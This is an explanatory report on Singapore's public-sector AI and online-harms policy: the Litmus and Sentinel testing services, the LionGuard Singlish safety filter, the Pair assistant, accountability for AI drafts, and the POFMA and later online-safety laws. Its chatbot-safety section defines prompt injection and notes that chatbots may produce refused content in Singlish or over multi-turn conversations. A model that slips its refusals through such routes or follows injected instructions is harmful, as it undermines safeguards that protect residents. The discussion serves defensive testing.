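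A chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score but be useless, and Goh and colleagues warn that even a perfect score does not mean zero risk. They had not yet extended the method to longer conversations or to prompts in several languages, so a user might, over ten messages, get a response that the chatbot had refused to give in the test.

The chatbot might refuse to write insults in standard English but produce some in Singlish, the local English that mixes in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The agency would then turn to Sentinel. According to GovTech Singapore, Sentinel's filters cover toxic language, leaks of personal data, made-up answers and prompt injection, in which a user slips instructions into a message to override the chatbot's own. GovTech made one of the filters, LionGuard, for Singlish.

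General filters can miss local insults. *LionGuard* (2024), the paper on the filter's first version, includes a message that used CECA, the abbreviation for a trade agreement with India, as an insult for Indians. LionGuard caught it, while filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta did not. But LionGuard missed a message calling permanent residents who had rejected citizenship "leeches", which OpenAI's and Meta's filters caught.

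In the second version of LionGuard, an OpenAI model converts each message into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. LionGuard itself, a much smaller program, uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the message is unsafe (Tan, Chua and colleagues, *LionGuard 2*, 2025). If the probability is too high, Sentinel can block the message before it reaches the chatbot. Sentinel can check the chatbot's reply in the same way before the resident sees it. The agency could then run Litmus again to check whether the filter had fixed the problem.

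When Puthucheary recommended LionGuard to Parliament, GovTech had not yet published this second version. In Tan and colleagues' tests on a later Singlish benchmark, the first version scored 58.4 out of 100, below the filters of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They used F1, a measure that is high only if a filter catches most of the unsafe messages and raises few false alarms. The second version scored 88.1, the highest of all the filters tested. In Tamil, one of Singapore's official languages, it scored 66.6, below the 73.4 of Google's filter. An agency with many Tamil-speaking users should therefore probably add another filter, and Sentinel lets it choose several.

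### Use and test results by 2026

Pair has spread quickly. GovInsider's *Government’s role important to ensure use of AI for public good* reported that it had 55,000 users towards the end of 2024, half of them active. In November 2025, MDDI (2025) reported that about 80 per cent of the 150,000 public officers had used it. Regular use is lower. Open Government Products' *Pair* (2026) reports 94,559 monthly active users, about 63 per cent of public officers, for a third quarter, most likely in 2025. The cost was S$10.40 a month per active user. The team also estimates that Pair saves 1.51 million hours a month, or 16 hours per active user. That is a large saving for a writing assistant, and the estimate depends on a guess at how long the tasks would have taken without it.

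In August 2026 Saktiandi Supaat of the PAP asked how many agencies used generative AI and how the government measured the gains and risks. MDDI (2026) replied that almost 70 per cent of officers used AI tools regularly but that the "depth and maturity" of adoption varied between agencies. It did not say how many agencies used generative AI, arguing that a count of AI systems would not be a meaningful measure of progress. It left each agency to assess benefits, costs and risks.

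Puthucheary had said that Litmus would launch in 2025. GovTech Singapore's annual report for the year to March 2025 listed both Litmus and Sentinel as launched. But in May GovTech's product page, *Sentinel* (2025), still labelled Sentinel a "proof of concept", and in August UNDP's *Responsible AI* (2025) described both as pilots. By April 2026, according to Thian's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*, agencies could obtain approved commercial language models with Sentinel already built in, and Litmus was available as a testing service. Litmus therefore launched roughly when he had said it would, though the exact date is unclear.

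There is less public evidence of how well the two services work. Puthucheary told Parliament that Sentinel could "accurately identify" attempts to infiltrate systems or trick AI models, but gave no figure. GovTech has published LionGuard's scores and the filter itself, so outsiders can test it. Goh and colleagues report that testing the pilot's two public chatbots revealed risks early and raised confidence, but the main text of their paper has no scores for either chatbot.

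Security is an argument for keeping such results private. In 2024 Puthucheary refused to name the systems that the Cybersecurity Act covers because the names could attract attackers, and a list of the prompts that defeat a chatbot would help them too. An overall score would reveal much less, and would let the public see whether a chatbot met the higher standard he promised in 2023.

### Who answers when AI drafts the work

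The government has kept the rule that Puthucheary stated in 2023. In May 2026, MDDI (2026) repeated that officers "remain responsible for the replies they draft", even when AI helps them. The rule is clear and prevents an officer from blaming the software for a wrong letter. It works well when the officer knows the subject and asks Pair only to tidy a draft.

It works less well for summaries of long documents, the first use that Puthucheary named. An officer who has not read the original cannot tell what the summary leaves out, and reading it in full would use up most of the time saved. When they are busy, many officers will presumably trust the summary.

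Ong and Allen raised another difficulty, the "problem of many hands". One officer might ask Pair for a summary, a second might write advice based on it, and a third might approve the advice. If the summary was wrong, it would be unclear who caused the mistake because all three contributed to it. Ong and Allen thought that holding individual officers responsible might make matters clearer, but that using such tools throughout the public service would require "deeper and more detailed reflection".

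The Cybersecurity Act amendments hold the provider of an essential service responsible for a system that another firm owns, but the provider can set terms by contract, and the Cyber Security Agency can order it to stop using the system. An officer who uses Pair is also responsible but has no comparable powers. If the model makes the same mistake for thousands of users, only the people who run Pair can correct it. The ministry tests tools for accuracy before officers use them, so in practice it accepts some responsibility for them. But neither Puthucheary's statements nor the 2026 reply settles who is at fault when an officer checks a text with reasonable care and still misses an error.

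AI agents make this harder, because they can send emails or change records without an officer reading each step. MDDI (2025) promised in November to approach them carefully because failures could have "cascading consequences". GovTech is now preparing agents for all 150,000 officers, and GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* (2026) reports that it is building a registry of who owns each agent and what it does. Officers without engineering backgrounds are increasingly expected to design such automations themselves, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). The registry will make it easier to find the person responsible after something goes wrong, but to prevent the mistake, that person would also need to be able to restrict what the agent may do and stop it in time.

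## Online falsehoods, scams and other online harms

The government has passed several laws against harmful online content since 2019, while businesses received voluntary guidance on AI. Puthucheary's best-documented role in these laws was at the beginning, when he sat on the parliamentary committee that recommended legislation.

### The Select Committee of 2018

In January 2018, Parliament appointed ten members to a Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods. Eight were from the PAP, including Puthucheary and K. Shanmugam, the minister for law and home affairs. The others were Pritam Singh of the Workers' Party and Chia Yong Yong, a nominated member. According to the Parliament of Singapore's *Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods*, the committee was to examine who spread falsehoods on purpose and why, how this could affect Singapore, and how the country should respond, including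 by legislation. Chong (2018) said in *Closing Remarks by Chairman Charles Chong, Deputy Speaker of Parliament* that the committee heard 65 witnesses over eight days in March.

Facebook's evidence mattered most to the case for a law. Its representative said that the company did not remove content merely because it was false, and that a state would have to issue a legally binding direction to get a falsehood taken down (Parliament of Singapore, *Summary of Evidence*, 2018).

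Puthucheary asked questions on 27 March, when four activists and content producers argued that existing laws were enough. Mohamad Salleh (2018), in *No need for new laws to tackle fake news, say activists*, reports that Puthucheary and Edwin Tong, another committee member, cited a poll by the government's feedback unit. About nine in ten respondents wanted more effective laws to require the removal or correction of false reports. Even if that figure is accurate, it does not settle who should decide what is false.

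He then questioned Kirsten Han, a freelance journalist, about a 2014 Facebook post that falsely alleged that two Muslim men in Myanmar had raped a Buddhist woman. The post went viral and armed mobs filled the streets of Mandalay. Han said that removing it at that point would not calm anyone, and might convince people that Facebook had something to hide. Puthucheary asked whether she would rather leave the post up and let hatred and violence spread. When she turned to Singapore's existing laws, he returned to the post and asked, "Do you want it taken down?", and she said no.

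His questioning was effective, and her answer is hard to accept for a post that was helping to bring out armed mobs. But his question rested on the assumption that leaving the post up would do more harm than removing it, which was the point she disputed. When Singh asked whether the state could ever order the removal of a post that incited violence, Han gave a more qualified answer, saying this should be "the very last resort".

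### "Harder to dislodge": the case for strong measures

The committee published its report, with 22 recommendations, on 20 September 2018. At the press conference that day, Puthucheary called deliberate falsehoods "a live and serious threat" to Singapore, according to The Nation's *Singapore govt to be given sweeping powers*. He said falsehoods were more easily believed than the truth, travelled further and faster, and were "much harder to dislodge", so the committee's measures needed to be comparably strong (Sim (2018), in *Select Committee releases 22 proposals to combat fake news*).

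Parliament of Singapore's *Report of the Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods* cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which Twitter users were 70 per cent more likely to pass on falsehoods than the truth. In another study, fewer than 20 per cent of users who had shared or liked a false tweet corrected it after others had debunked it. Foreign trolls reportedly spent only US$200 to organise a protest and a counter-protest at the same Islamic library in the United States.

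These findings support acting quickly, but the committee also found that people tend to reject corrections that conflict with their view of the world, and that corrections often fail to reach the people who saw the falsehood. It therefore recommended a range of measures, including lessons in schools, a fact-checking coalition, cutting off advertising revenue and, in serious cases, criminal penalties. It said new government powers should take effect "in a matter of hours", with safeguards against misuse.

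All ten members, including Singh, agreed to the report. It set out principles for a law but did not draft one, so Singh could sign it and still oppose the bill that followed. In *What's the definition of a deliberate online falsehood*, published in her newsletter We, The Citizens, Han complained that the report did not even define its subject. The committee answered such concerns by saying that the law had long defined falsehoods and that courts regularly identified them. This is a fair answer, but it supports the opposition's later argument for leaving the decision to the courts.

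### Puthucheary's defence of the hearings

Puthucheary told BuzzFeed News, in *Why A New Fake News Law In Singapore*, that the committee had designed an open process so that "a wide variety of views" could be heard, recorded and debated. People had disagreed at the start about how serious the problem was. The process was open by local standards. The PAP had rarely held public hearings before passing a law, and the committee livestreamed most of its hearings, although it heard some national security evidence in private.

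Critics objected to how the committee treated witnesses who disagreed with it. Tong questioned Han and the other activists for more than five hours. Jolovan Wham, an activist who followed them, waited seven hours and was given five minutes. Thum Ping Tjin, a historian who also opposed a new law, debated with Shanmugam for about six hours. The committee later gave "no weight" to Thum's evidence because it believed he had misrepresented his post at Oxford University. "We came to the conclusion that he lied," Puthucheary said. Thum denied it, and the chair of the Oxford project he belonged to wrote in his support.

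A witness's credentials matter when the committee has to take his word for something, but much less when he argues that Singapore already had enough laws, because members could assess that argument for themselves. Han and Thum also thought the outcome had been certain from the start, since Shanmugam had called a new law a "no-brainer" before the committee existed. Thum took part anyway because he thought refusing would give the government an excuse not to consult again, while taking part and drawing attention to it would raise expectations for next time.

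### How POFMA works

The government introduced the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Bill in April 2019. More than 120 academics wrote to the education minister, Ong Ye Kung, saying the bill could lead scholars to censor themselves. In a speech to Parliament published by Singapore's Ministry of Education (2019), Ong said that Puthucheary, Shanmugam and Tong had held dialogue sessions at the universities, and that he hoped these had largely met the academics' concerns. He did not say what Puthucheary told the academics.

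Parliament debated the bill on 7 and 8 May. Shanmugam opened the debate, Tong explained the main provisions, and S. Iswaran, then Puthucheary's minister, spoke in support. The arguments for the bill below come from these three and other PAP members, not from Puthucheary, but they show the position of the government in which he served.

The law covers false statements of fact, not opinions. Shanmugam illustrated the difference with a false report about Sweden. Anyone may say that the police do not have things under control, because that is an opinion, but the claim that there are 50 areas too dangerous for the police to enter is a statement of fact, which can be true or false.

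Before acting on such a claim about Singapore, a minister would have to decide that it was false and that action was in the public interest. The law's grounds of public interest include security, public health, public finances and friendly relations with other countries. They also include preventing a loss of public confidence in the government's performance of its duties. The list is open-ended because, Shanmugam said, people could work around a closed one.

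The minister would then instruct an official body to issue an order, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Singapore introduces legislation to combat online falsehoods* (2019) explains. A correction order requires a notice that the statement is false, but the original post can stay up beside it. The correction then appears where people see the falsehood, which addresses one of the weaknesses the committee had found, though people may still not believe the correction. An order to stop communication requires the person to take the statement down.

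A person who receives an order must obey it before challenging it. They can appeal first to the minister who made the decision and then to the High Court. They can also seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the minister acted lawfully.

### Ministers or courts

The Workers' Party accepted that online falsehoods were a problem, but wanted courts to make the first decision. Singh pointed out that a new harassment law would let courts protect individuals quickly, and argued that they could act as quickly against online falsehoods. Shanmugam replied that nobody could guarantee a judge within hours, and that if the people behind a statement contested the case, due process would require a hearing. Cedric Foo of the PAP added that falsehoods about riots or racial conflict were more urgent than harassment of an individual. Tham (2019) and colleagues at the Straits Times reported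 these exchanges in *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Bill was passed*.

Shanmugam was probably right about the need for speed, at least for a rumour that could start a riot that night. But urgency only justifies letting a minister act first. It does not explain why the person who receives the order should have to start the court case. The law could have let ministers act at once and required them to get a judge's approval within a few days. Shanmugam objected to any such arrangement because the government would have to go to court every time. He expected most orders to go to technology companies, which could easily afford a challenge. That is less reassuring for someone who wrote a post and may care much more than Facebook does about defending it.

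Sylvia Lim, chairman of the Workers' Party, made what seems the most damaging criticism. She said people challenging an order would have to show that their statement was true, although the government often held the relevant information. She also said the High Court could not examine whether the order had been in the public interest, and she thought judicial review was hard to win. Murali Pillai of the PAP had argued that an order issued for political ends would fail the public interest test. But if Lim was right about the court's powers, the minister who issued the order would also be the main judge of whether it passed that test.

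Other members of her party raised political concerns. Dennis Tan said that no fake news law elsewhere treated declining confidence in the government as a ground for action, and that doing so could deter honest criticism. Low Thia Khiang, a former party leader, alleged a hidden political agenda, as Mothership's *Low Thia Khiang* (2019) reports. Png Eng Huat feared that a governing party in trouble could use the law to win an election. Iswaran answered that senior civil servants would hold the ministers' powers during an election period. He also said that courts, not ministers, would decide on penalties, and that people under an order could still disclose it and comment on it online. The transfer of powers only partly addresses Png's fear, since those officials work for ministers before the election and may do so again after it.

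Members passed the bill by 72 votes to nine, with three nominated members abstaining. All nine votes against came from the Workers' Party.

### Scams and personal data

The parties disagree much less about scams, because nobody defends them as free speech. In his March 2024 budget speech, Puthucheary justified the ScamShield app as a service that the market would not supply. Open Government Products, the team behind Pair, built it with the police and the National Crime Prevention Council. The app blocks calls from known scam numbers and filters suspicious text messages.

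The state has a good economic reason to provide such a service. When one person reports a scammer's number, everyone else who uses the app benefits, but a company can't easily charge them for that benefit. The police also receive reports that no company has. Still, companies such as Truecaller sell call blocking, so his argument applies better to a free national service that uses police information than to call blocking in general.

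Police reported scam losses of about S$650 million in 2023 and S$1.1 billion in 2024. Losses might have been higher without the app, but blocking known numbers was not enough. In most cases, scammers persuaded victims to transfer the money themselves.

In 2025 Puthucheary also spoke about scammers exploiting personal data. A caller who knows a person's name, address and bank is more convincing than one who has to guess, and may be using a number that no one has reported yet. Protecting personal data therefore helps prevent scams as well as preserve privacy.

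### Four more laws, 2022 to 2025

Parliament passed four further laws on online harms between 2022 and 2025. Puthucheary's colleagues led all of them and made the case for each.

| Year | Law | Who led it | Who gives the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Online Safety (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act | Josephine Teo | IMDA |
| 2023 | Online Criminal Harms Act | Josephine Teo, as Second Minister for Home Affairs | Officers whom the minister designates |
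| 2024 | Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act | Josephine Teo | The Returning Officer, who runs the election |
| 2025 | Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act (OSRA) | Josephine Teo and Edwin Tong | A commissioner for online safety |

The 2022 law lets the IMDA order social media services to block material such as incitement to terrorism or suicide, and requires the largest services to have systems for protecting users. The 2023 law covers online activity that helps people commit crimes. It lets officers act earlier against scams than against most other offences. For instance, they can have an account blocked when they suspect someone is preparing to use it for a scam. This fits the view Puthucheary gave Parliament three months earlier, that the government should deal with AI-assisted scams as scams.

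The Select Committee warned in 2018 that deepfakes, or fake video and audio of real people, had become fairly easy and cheap to make. The 2024 law bans realistic deepfakes that show an election candidate saying or doing something they did not, even if they flatter the candidate. The ban runs only from the formal calling of an election to the close of polling. At other times, the government would have to use POFMA or another law.

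Under all four laws, officials rather than ministers give the orders. This meets part of the Workers' Party's objection to POFMA, but the officials are still part of the executive, and courts do not make the first decision. OSRA gives courts a larger role by also letting victims sue the person who harmed them and, in some circumstances, the platform.

Parliament passed OSRA on 5 November 2025, nearly six months after Puthucheary left the digital ministry. It covers 13 kinds of harm, including sexual deepfakes, and lets victims ask the commissioner to have material removed without first going to court. The government planned to open the commissioner's office in the first half of 2026. The office would start with harassment, stalking, the publication of people's private details, and the abuse of intimate images and images of children, then add the other harms in stages.
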